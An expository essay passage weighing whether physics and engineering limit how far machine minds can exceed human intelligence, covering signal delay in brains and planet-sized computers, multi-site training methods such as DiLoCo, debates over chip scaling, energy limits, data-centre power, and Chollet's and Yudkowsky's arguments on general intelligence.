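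Signal delay is far from limiting machine minds at the human level. A machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and still have room for more than a billion brain volumes. The limit matters to someone who wants to maximize both speed and size in one mind. Doubling the speed halves the maximum width, which cuts the volume to an eighth. Each remaining component does twice as many operations a second, so the mind's total output falls to a quarter. A builder with plenty of material and energy who wanted one mind to do as much thinking as possible would therefore make it large and slow.

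### Delay in brains

Signals between the halves of a real brain mostly travel much more slowly than the 120 metres a second in Bostrom's calculation. *Time is of the essence* (1994) reports that most fibres in the human corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves, are less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. On an average insulated fibre between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head, a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross. At 120 metres a second it would cover three metres in that time. A round trip takes over 50 milliseconds, so if a single mind required round trips of 10 milliseconds or less, the human brain would not qualify. Bostrom's 10-millisecond allowance is a convenient example and probably too strict. With 50 milliseconds, the machine that thinks 10,000 times faster could be 750 metres across.

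Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they soon take up too much space and energy. By Balasubramanian's figures, doubling a fibre's speed takes four times the width and energy, and the wider fibre fills 16 times the space. According to Scientific American, if the corpus callosum kept the two halves of a larger brain equally well connected, with fibres thick enough to prevent extra delay, it would push the halves apart and cancel any benefit. Long fibres already take up a greater share of larger brains. Zhang and Sejnowski's *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* derives a rule in which the volume of long-distance wiring grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the volume of grey matter, so ten times the grey matter needs about 21 times the wiring.

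As a compromise, brains have a few fast links and many slow ones. Liewald, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, examined three human brains under an electron microscope and found fibres from 0.16 to 9 thousandths of a millimetre thick, more than a fiftyfold range. The mix also changes with brain size. Wang, Shultz and colleagues (2008), in *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling*, found a shift away from compact fibres as brains increase in size from shrews to whales. Even so, according to Scientific American, a signal takes more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's.

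Faster connections between brain areas seem to be associated with higher mental ability in people. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel in which people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas had higher IQs. Edward Bullmore and his collaborators found that people with the fastest and most direct communication had the best working memory, though they tested only 29 people. Neither result shows that faster connections caused the better scores.

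Delay may also explain why the two halves of the brain do different jobs. One crossing between the halves adds little delay, but a task that requires groups of neurons to signal repeatedly until they settle on an answer would need many crossings if those groups were in different halves. *Time is of the essence* proposes that the neurons for each such task therefore cluster in one half. If so, larger brains should have more specialized halves, and those of elephants and whales should be among the most specialized.

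Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested this in 28 species, using preference for one hand or paw as the sign of a lopsided brain. Species with larger brains had more right-handed animals and fewer left-handed ones. The share of animals with no preference was predicted to fall as brain size increased, but it did not depend on brain size. The team made three predictions for brain mass and the same three for number of neurons, and two of the six held. Because the two measures were almost perfectly correlated, this is effectively one in three. Hand preference is also a crude sign of how a brain divides its work, and the sample contained too many primates. *Diffusion tractography reveals pervasive asymmetry of cerebral white matter tracts*, a study of the bottlenose dolphin, fits the prediction for whales better, but it covers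 only one species.

Larger brains have more specialised areas, which some biologists took as a mark of intelligence. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that specialisation is mostly a way of coping with poor connections. He notes that a cow's brain has 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and that neurons can't grow fast enough to stay equally well connected over such a range. On his view, larger brains use part of their extra size to compensate for the problems that size causes. Larger machines also have longer connections, but their signals travel more than a million times faster than a brain's, so these problems begin at a far greater size.

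### Planet-sized minds

Bostrom's co-author on evolution, Anders Sandberg, had earlier asked how large a computer physics would allow and whether it could still be one mind. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures delay by a ratio,

S = length / (speed × time)

where "time" is the time that one component takes for one step. S is roughly the number of steps that a component completes while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second and its neurons take about a thousandth of a second for each step, so S is about 1. For a microprocessor of 1999 it was between a hundredth and a thousandth. A later post on Sandberg's blog, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives the human brain a range from 0.1 to 10, because its delays vary from a few milliseconds to 100.

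Zeus, one of the designs in Sandberg's paper, is a sphere of diamond-like carbon with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Diamond would collapse under its own weight at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres. Each processor takes a trillionth of a second per step, so Sandberg had to make it 0.3 millimetres wide for a signal to cross it in one step (S = 1). Each processor connects to about 100 others, and only one link in a hundred is long. Even so, the long links take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer 1,350 metres thick around the wiring, much as the cortex surrounds the white matter of a brain.

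Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre of Zeus to its surface. For the planet as a whole, S is about 40 billion. A processor that sent a signal to the far side would complete more than 100 billion steps before receiving a reply.

Sandberg still thinks, on psychological grounds, that such an object might be one mind. People act as wholes on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, but they can react much faster because low-level systems handle most of the response while a slower level regulates them. People take credit for actions that the lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before the person was aware of them. They also still feel like one person after losing the corpus callosum. Sandberg conjectures that adding more levels would let much larger minds stay unified, with the highest levels running very slowly and the lowest doing nearly everything.

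The conjecture is reasonable, but its evidence is about how unified people feel. A person without a corpus callosum may feel like one mind and still be worse at tasks that need the two halves of the brain to exchange a lot of detail. The headroom argument depends on whether a spread-out system can do the work of one enormous mind, and a feeling of unity is weak evidence that it can. Sandberg set aside limits from software and the mathematics of computing, and wrote that these might be harder to overcome than the limits from physics.

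Sandberg's reasoning also gives a looser limit than Bostrom's. If a mind needs to act as a whole only every tenth of a second or so, a human-like mind at normal speed could extend 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the width of the Earth. That is 20 times Bostrom's distance, entirely because Sandberg allows 100 milliseconds for a one-way signal and Bostrom allows 5. At 10,000 times human speed, Sandberg's allowance gives three kilometres. The maximum width of a fast mind is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 20, mostly because nobody knows how much signal delay is acceptable within a step of thought.

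Heat may limit the size of a mind before signal delay does. The blog post considers a sphere that cools only by radiating from its surface. Even at 3,600 kelvin, where molecular matter melts, a solid ball of chips giving off 100 watts per cubic centimetre could have a radius of no more than 29 centimetres. For a sphere 150 metres across, the same formula allows about 0.4 watts per cubic centimetre. A building-sized mind made of today's chips would therefore need a lot of space between them for coolant, which would make signals travel further. Slowing the components down reduces their heat proportionally more than their output, which is another reason the largest minds would be slow. The post calculates that a planet-sized system could stay synchronised only at about 25 steps a second.

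### Training one model at several sites

Companies already deal with a mild version of this problem when they train one model in several places. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each kilometre adds about 5 microseconds. A signal between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart takes about 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the same delay Bostrom allows. A chip that runs a billion steps a second runs ten million steps in that time.

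In the usual method of training, many copies of the model process different pieces of text, then combine their adjustments to the parameters before any of them continues. If each step takes a second or more, a delay of 10 milliseconds adds little time. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle. A model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 24 gigabytes of adjustments at every step, which take 38 seconds to send over a connection of 5 gigabits a second. The slowest copy also holds up all the others, and a single broken chip can stop the whole training run.

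A method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces the traffic between sites. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for many steps without exchanging data with the others. The sites then combine the parameter changes from all the copies into one adjustment and continue from the result. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a version that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so each fragment is updated every 24 steps. A central program combines the updates that have arrived without waiting for sites that are late or broken.

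The Google team tested models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each with eight separate copies. The models matched ordinary training at every size while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. For the 5-billion model, average scores were 69.8 against 70.1 on text and 58.8 against 58.7 on images. The method also loses less time to breakdowns. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, a chip fails about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of that case, ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time and the new method 88 percent. The team's physical tests used on the order of a thousand chips.

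*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a larger run, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard tests, and its training needed 236 times less bandwidth. These models still have far fewer parameters than Chinchilla.

The copies need some minimum amount of coordination. In one of the Google team's experiments, the copies ran on chips of different speeds. When the central program went ahead as soon as any single copy reported, the average score on images fell to 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight. A short wait for slower copies brought the score back to 37.0 and kept all the chips busy. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites continue without ever agreeing exactly, as long as their disagreement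 stays small, and also describes a trade-off between keeping chips busy and keeping training stable. Copies can evidently drift apart for a while if something regularly brings them closer together again.

Developers can spread a model's training over a continent because learning tolerates delay much better than thinking does. The finished model is a single set of parameters that a company normally runs in one place. Suppose it produces 100 tokens a second, or one every 10 milliseconds, and someone moves half of its layers to a site 1,000 kilometres away. Each token depends on the one before, so each would need a round trip between the sites, and the model would run at half its original speed or less.

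### One mind or a group

A system larger than the delay limit can still work, but its parts have to proceed without waiting for signals from each other, so it looks less like one mind and more like a group. The distinction is blurred in DiLoCo, where each copy is a complete model that could answer questions by itself between exchanges, but the copies are nearly the same again after each exchange. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares the process to merging, which combines several separately trained models into one. Whether to call the copies parts of one learner or several learners is largely a matter of taste and doesn't affect what they can do.

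The importance of signal delay depends on how much it hinders each task. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes his idea of collective superintelligence as especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done at the same time. It can improve by adding more minds or by organising them better. Bostrom contrasts it with a superintelligence of higher quality, able to do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. If the room for improvement comes mostly from quality, a limit on the size of a single mind matters more than it would if the improvement came from adding minds.

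Yudkowsky's ranking, which puts size above the number of minds, suggests that the loss would be serious. But in his main example, Kasparov's game against thousands of players, the players could share their thinking only through speech and text. They had plenty of time for each move, so delay was not their main difficulty. The copies in the Google experiments exchange the parameters themselves. For the 9-billion model, each copy sends about 375 million numbers at every step. Machines that can do this are far better connected than any human team, even if they are a thousand kilometres apart.

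Long waits would still be a nuisance for very fast minds. At 10,000 times human speed, a reply by fibre takes 100 seconds of thinking time from 1,000 kilometres away and about 33 minutes from the other side of the world. Physical events would also seem slow. Bostrom writes that a mind at this speed could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to last about 75 minutes to such a mind. Human scientists collaborate well with colleagues who take half an hour to answer an email, so a planet-wide group of fast minds could probably do the same, and its members could also swap memories.

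A group of separate sites would do badly at a problem that is one long chain of steps, in which each step needs the last one's result and more knowledge than a single site can hold. The group would spend nearly all its time waiting for signals between sites, and adding sites would make it slower. But a site 150 metres wide could hold a great deal of knowledge, so such problems are probably rare.

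## Engineering limits on the size of machines

A mind 150 metres across could hold an enormous amount of hardware before signal delay became a problem, but someone would have to make the chips, pay for them and supply the electricity. Some critics of the headroom argument think engineering will limit machines much as calories and childbirth limited brains. If they are right, premise 4 fails, because machines would reach new limits soon after escaping the biological ones.

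Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* splits the compute that goes into training a network into four factors:

c = training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilisation rate

Most of the processors are GPUs, chips first designed for graphics. A processor's peak speed is the most operations it can do each second, and its utilisation rate is roughly the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A limit on one factor stops growth only if builders can't make up for it with the others.

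### Dettmers on memory and distance

In December 2025 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers published a sweeping version of the objection in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do whatever people can do. Dettmers is an expert on quantisation, the storing of a network's parameters in fewer bits so that the network runs on less hardware. He said a month later that an AI model had written over 95 percent of the essay's text from his dictation.

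Dettmers starts from the fact that computation is physical. A chip has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and he says that the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help less with moving data. His example is caches, the stores of data that a processor keeps close to its arithmetic circuits. Large caches are slower than small ones built with the same technology because they are further away. Memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

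How much this matters depends on what the chip is doing. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2,000-by-2,000 tables takes about 16 billion operations but moves only 12 million numbers in or out of memory, or about 1,300 operations for each number moved. Doubling both dimensions of the tables doubles that ratio. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concludes that data movement within a single chip is negligible once the tables have more than about 10 million entries in total. Traffic between chips is a separate problem. Epoch is concerned with training runs of more than about 10²⁸ operations, roughly 600 times Ord's figure for GPT-4.

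Memory is a much bigger obstacle when a finished model answers a question. The model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch a new parameter for every two operations. Companies get round this by answering many users at once, so the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Dettmers similarly says that running a large model efficiently requires many users.

### Exponential costs

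Dettmers, like Thorstad and Ord, argues that linear progress needs exponential resources. He thinks this applies to ideas as well as hardware. Independent ideas can each make a big difference, but new ideas in a crowded field mostly refine old ones. GPUs used to improve exponentially, which offset the exponential demand for resources, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains. Dettmers thinks this ended when performance per dollar stopped rising around 2018. He says manufacturers have since added features that each gave a one-time improvement, and in late 2025 he estimated that scaling could continue for perhaps one or two more years.

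Falling chip prices would not delay this deadline by much. Suppose a developer spends a billion dollars on a training run and then quadruples the compute every year, which is the pace Ord reports. If the price of computing never falls, the cost reaches a trillion dollars in five years. If the price halves every two years, it takes about six and a half. So Dettmers could be wrong about chips and still be right that fourfold annual growth has to end within a decade. Developers could keep increasing compute after that, but more slowly.

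He applies the same reasoning to brains. He says a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons almost exactly, and that cooking let our ancestors get more energy from their food. In his account, brains then stopped growing because a pregnant woman can't feed both a larger brain of her own and a larger one in her fetus. He thinks this makes present human intelligence "a physical boundary", and that digital computers are close to a similar one.

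This confuses a stopping point with an upper limit, because a machine can draw on a power station. Cordey and colleagues' measurements also cast doubt on the biology.

Dettmers also has a demanding definition of AGI that includes physical work. He expects robots to have little impact because the data to train them costs too much to collect, factories already have specialised machines, and many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. If he is right, machines may not take over every human job soon. But headroom concerns thinking, so a machine that can't do physical work could still use it.

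### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the computing company Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. He argues that developers waste most of the capacity of the chips they already own. Leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and finished models often use less than 10 percent. He adds that the models of 2025 had trained on older hardware, so those models did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips. He also points out that current models already help engineers write fast chip software.

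The 20 percent figure is uncertain. Together AI gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example, but Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* calculates about 37 percent for the same model from published data. Perfect software would make training five times faster if the figure is 20 percent, and 2.7 times faster if it is 37 percent. Nobody will write perfect software, and even a fivefold gain equals only about 14 months of growth in compute at the rate of fourfold a year.

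Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, which use half the memory of 8-bit ones. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's own 4-bit format trains a large model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit numbers and runs finished models up to 3 times as fast. Converting a DeepSeek model to this format changed its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning by only a point or two. These figures come from a company that sells chips, and results also depend on the format, since a rival 4-bit format needed 36 percent more training tokens to reach the same loss. If both of Fu's gains were achieved in full, they would multiply to 9.5 (5 × 1.9), close to the tenfold improvement that Together AI expects.

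Better software can make the same hardware much faster. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes an AMD chip whose output on a new DeepSeek model rose 110-fold in 26 days, from about 20 tokens a second, as engineers made 31 sets of changes to the code. But they started from the first version that worked at all, so most of the gain was speed the chip would have had from the start with better software.

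Developers can therefore make each of the gains Fu describes only once, as with the features Dettmers lists. Utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, and the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. The two disagree mainly about how much improvement remains. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the constant movement of data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed unused performance.

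Neither of them shows that ability must stop rising when hardware growth stops. Dettmers himself notes that the small Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai have come close to the best models with far fewer resources. He means this as a warning to companies that have spent heavily on data centres, but it also suggests that better methods can replace hardware. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute supports the same conclusion.

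Dettmers answers that the design of networks is nearly finished too, because the transformer moves information about as efficiently as physics allows. This is the weakest part of his essay, because even if transformers move information that well, they may still learn inefficiently. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a transformer needs.

### Whether chips have stopped improving

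Dettmers lists features that each gave a one-time gain. The first were 16-bit numbers and circuits for multiplying matrices, followed by high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor, better hardware for moving data, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks only the arrangement of chips in racks and data centres can still be improved much, and that these improvements will run out in 2026 or 2027.

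Chip speeds still seem to be growing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, finds that peak speed doubled every 1.44 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.69 years for 32-bit. At those rates, chips get 18 to 29 times faster in seven years. Memory size and bandwidth grew more slowly, which supports what Dettmers says about moving data.

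These figures don't refute him, because he was talking about performance per dollar, and a chip that doubles in speed may also double in price. According to Asterisk, the number of transistors that fit into a given area is still growing exponentially for buyers who will pay any price, but at the best available price it stopped growing more than a decade ago. A trend fitted to nearly twenty years of chips could also hide a slowdown in the last few years.

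Chips of the present kind will probably stop getting faster at some point. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* assumes that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a single silicon atom. It combines a model of how a chip's features change over time with a model of how those features affect its speed. It predicts that speeds will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. Dettmers also expects the gains to end, though perhaps years sooner.

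Builders could in principle keep adding circuits by stacking them in three dimensions, as brains do. Dettmers rejected this idea in older forum comments, posted as tim_dettmers. He wrote that a brain, running on about 20 watts, packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any conventional computer ever will, and that equally dense silicon would overheat. Even with perfect cooling, he said, nobody could manufacture it, since memory chips with just a few extra layers already fail too often to be worth making. He may well be right about density, but a data centre doesn't need to be as dense as a brain because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

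### The limits that physics sets

Spending more or waiting longer raises the limits that price and construction time place on a machine's size, but not the limits set by physics. Only physics could set an upper limit, so the important question for premise 4 is how far today's machines are from that limit.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings as heat, and the amount is at least

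k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose a chip does 10¹⁴ operations a second on one kilowatt, and each operation erases 1,000 bits. It uses about 3.5 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing them. Engineers can't get close to that minimum, because heat would randomly flip bits stored with so little energy. Keeping the chance of an error down to one in 10¹⁵ takes about 50 times the minimum. The chip therefore uses about 70,000 times as much energy as a reliable machine at the limit, before counting the energy needed to move data. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less, but nobody has built a competitive one.

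The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated much higher limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how fast it can change from one state to a distinguishably different one. A system with energy E can do at most 4E/h operations a second, where h is Planck's constant. A kilogram of matter that turned all its mass into energy for computing would do about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, compared with Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the human brain.

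Lloyd's machine would be far hotter than the centre of the Sun, so it isn't a realistic target. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts argues that extreme AI scenarios focus on what is logically possible and neglect what is physically possible. He imagines some computers becoming black holes before they become godlike. The criticism is fair, but a limit about 36 orders of magnitude above the brain would not prevent a machine from being merely much more intelligent than a person. If physics limits such machines, it will be through heat and the time and energy needed to move data.

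### Whether the brain is already near the optimum

Jacob Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the brain is already close to the best energy efficiency a practical machine could reach.

The size of the gap depends on how many signals each synapse is assumed to handle. If 100 trillion synapses share 20 watts and each handles one signal a second, a signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 67 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, not far from Moravec's figure of a hundred million. At 100 signals a second, the gap shrinks to 670,000, close to Yudkowsky's half a million.

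Cannell objects that these gaps leave out the extra energy that a synapse's analogue arithmetic needs. An analogue signal has to stand out from thermal noise, so distinguishing 256 levels takes roughly 256², or about 65,000, times as much energy as distinguishing on from off. If synapses were that precise, the gap of 67 million would fall to about 1,000, and the gap of 670,000 to about 10. The energy needed to send signals along nerve fibres would account for much of the rest. If synapses distinguish only 16 levels, however, they need only 256 times as much energy, and the larger gap would still be about 260,000. Cannell's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how precise synapses are and how often they are active.

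Cannell's follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, partly answers a critic, DaemonicSigil, who had disputed his account of efficiency. One general reply to claims like Cannell's is that the energy needed to send a signal depends on the medium. Light in a good glass fibre travels about 15 kilometres before it loses half its power, whereas nerve fibres and metal wires use energy all along their length. But converting electrical signals into light and back takes energy, so fibre helps most over long distances and does little for the short links inside a chip.

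Cannell argues against "foom", the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within hours or days. If brains and chips are both near the practical limits of efficiency, an AI can't make its existing hardware a thousand times more efficient, so such a sudden jump is much less likely. This is a good argument against very rapid progress, but a much weaker one against the idea that machines could eventually far surpass brains, since they can still use far more power.

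### Power, money and construction time

The largest AI data centre in operation uses about 946 megawatts, according to a ranking that Epoch AI published in September 2026. That is enough to power about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each.

Some forecasters expect far larger sites. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a 100-gigawatt cluster by 2030. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* calls it unrealistic to expect one within six years and expects the robot revolution to take decades. It notes that gas power plants tend to be small, while nuclear, wind and solar plants need more land. Going from 946 megawatts to 100 gigawatts takes nearly seven doublings, or one every seven or eight months until the end of 2030. The article is probably right about the date, but its objections don't rule out building such a cluster later.

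Epoch's 2024 forecast was more modest, judging that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Epoch expected a single site to have 1 to 5 gigawatts for training by then. With four years to go, the largest site is just below that range, so the power forecast is on track. But Epoch was forecasting what companies could build, and they may choose not to pay for it.

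Companies have been willing to pay so far. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of that money goes on running models, not training them. If spending on training grew at the same rate, developers would need to get 2.3 times as much compute out of each dollar every year for training compute to grow fourfold annually. Better chips and better utilisation may provide that for a while, but chips alone have not improved so fast. Growth in training compute will most likely slow rather than stop suddenly.

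Builders currently complain about two bottlenecks, memory and electricity. High-bandwidth memory is scarce, and a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. Money and time solve both problems, because manufacturers can build more memory factories and developers can generate power on site.

Several other engineering limits could restrict size first. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so cooling has to grow in step with power. Developers are reluctant to train a model for several years because their methods would be outdated by the end of the run. Ord notes that good new text is getting scarce. And a network with 100 times the parameters costs about 100 times as much to run for each token, which few customers may be willing to pay.

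### How far above the human level these limits lie

Matching the brain's raw computing power is no longer difficult. A chip at the performance plateau Epoch forecasts would do 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is one to ten times Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. If each chip needed a kilowatt, a site like today's largest could run about 946,000 of them, matching at least that many brains. Moravec's estimate may be far too low, but even if the true figure is a thousand times higher, the site would still match more than 900 brains.

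The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75 percent probability that a single top-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run an AI as clever as von Neumann at human speed. The estimate, which the post describes as a guess, assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient. Training the AI might take far more computing than running it.

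The critics' strongest remaining argument rests on the gap between the computation needed to run a machine mind and the computation needed to train one. If today's methods need 10³⁰ training operations to reach human ability at everything, Epoch's forecast for 2030 falls short by a factor of five, and limits on money or electricity could hold machines at about the human level for years. Nobody knows the real figure, so this could happen.

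But it would limit only one way of learning. A human brain running on 20 watts uses about 19 billion joules over 30 years, as much as a 946-megawatt site uses in 20 seconds, and a person becomes a competent adult within that energy budget. Physics therefore allows some method of learning that uses far less energy than the present one, even if Cannell is right that no machine can beat the brain's efficiency by much. A developer who found such a method would already have enough chips and electricity to go far beyond one brain's worth of learning.

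Engineering limits are therefore likely to affect when machines pass the human level, and how much it costs, more than how far they can go. They resemble the trade-offs that stopped brains from growing in one respect: developers will stop enlarging machines when the extra ability is no longer worth the money. One site can already supply as much power as tens of millions of brains use, so that point is probably well above the human level, unless each increase in hardware adds too little ability for anyone to pay for it.

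## Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

Limits on chips and electricity matter only if a larger machine mind would be more capable. Some critics doubt that it would be, because they think intelligence belongs to a brain, a body and a culture together, so improving the brain alone achieves little. If they are right, premise 5 fails, because a cleverer machine in the same world would not get much more done. Brain size would also be the wrong quantity to compare.

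In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He was attacking Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines. Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

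### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Three flips can come out in eight ways. Suppose all eight are equally likely, and someone sees the first two flips and guesses the third. After two heads, the only possible sequences are heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails, so either guess is right half the time. The same holds after any other pair, and for any number of flips, so a brilliant forecaster will be right no more often than one who always bets against the evidence.

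The average counts every possible sequence equally, and almost no sequence has a pattern. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 coin flips but fewer than 2⁵⁰ computer programs shorter than 50 bits, so those programs can generate fewer than one in a million billion of the sequences. In a world picked at random from all possible worlds, the past is no guide to the future, so nobody can learn anything. Yudkowsky points out that someone who believed all sequences were equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give the next flip a 50% chance of being tails.

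The real world has patterns, and in such a world some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so the first guess is 50 percent, and after four heads and no tails the guess is five in six. The table compares the rule with two forecasters who never learn. It gives their average loss per flip over 100 flips, calculated in the same way as for a language model, so lower is better.

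| Heads in 100 flips | Always says 50 percent | Always says 73 percent | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Laplace's rule nearly matches the 73 percent specialist on the specialist's own coin and beats it easily on the others. On the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, the rule scores only 0.02 per flip worse than the forecaster who always says 50 percent. Yudkowsky argues that a general method may do worse than a specialist on the specialist's own problem, but only slightly.

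The rule is still narrow, because it only counts heads and tails. If they alternated perfectly, it would keep predicting about 50 percent, while a person would soon spot the pattern. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can carry out, above the person. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones.

Yudkowsky is right that the theorem is no obstacle to machines, since it would equally prove that people reason no better than mice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called Chollet's use of it "not a promising sign". But Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't show how far machines could surpass people, because nobody knows how close a machine that people could build would come to the ideal.

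Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, revived the argument in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people seem general only to themselves, and that they play chess badly because they lack the memory to search through many moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but thinks a system designed like the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

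LeCun returned to the subject as a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). According to The Decoder's summary, the paper argues that definitions of general intelligence that cover everything conflict with the theorem, while definitions that cover only what humans can do are not general. This does not count against headroom, since if people are specialists who play chess badly because their memories are small, a machine with a larger memory has plenty of room to outperform them.

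### Bodies and upbringing

Chollet next claims that every mind is specialised, an octopus's in being an octopus and a human's in being human. He imagines a newborn human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor and doubts that it would survive more than a few days. A human brain has built-in expectations, such as having hands that grab and eyes on a moving head.

Yudkowsky answers that human brains solve a much broader problem than octopus brains do, since people have walked on the Moon. Chollet could cite the Moon landings as evidence for his own side, because the astronauts depended on suits, rockets and mathematics that thousands of other people had supplied.

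The octopus example raises the question of how hard it is to unlearn a built-in expectation. Yudkowsky suggests that the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, might be like the forecaster who always says 73 percent and can't learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails counted in advance, which starts at 73 percent but can change. Even then, the change can be slow. If the real coin came up heads 7 percent of the time, the rule's estimate would be 13 percent after 1,000 flips and just under 8 percent after 10,000. So specialisation can slow learning without preventing it. Yudkowsky mainly objects that Chollet shows only that a mind needs some experience of a new body, and that it hardly matters if an AI takes three days to get it. He adds that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to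 drive cars.

Chollet also cites feral children, who grew up without human company. He says they don't develop human intelligence and can no longer acquire language when they return to society, though he concedes that the evidence is scarce. Those children had also suffered years of neglect, which could damage a mind in other ways. Yudkowsky compares their case to the visual cortex, the part of the human brain that handles sight, which develops badly without visual input even though the information needed for sight isn't stored in the light. Light was always present, so evolution never produced a visual cortex that develops properly without it. Children have likewise always grown up among people, so their need for company does not show how much of their intelligence comes from outside.

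Psychologists have also run the reverse experiment by raising chimpanzees in their own homes, and none of the animals came close to learning a language. This bears on Chollet's claim because a human upbringing evidently isn't enough without something like a human brain.

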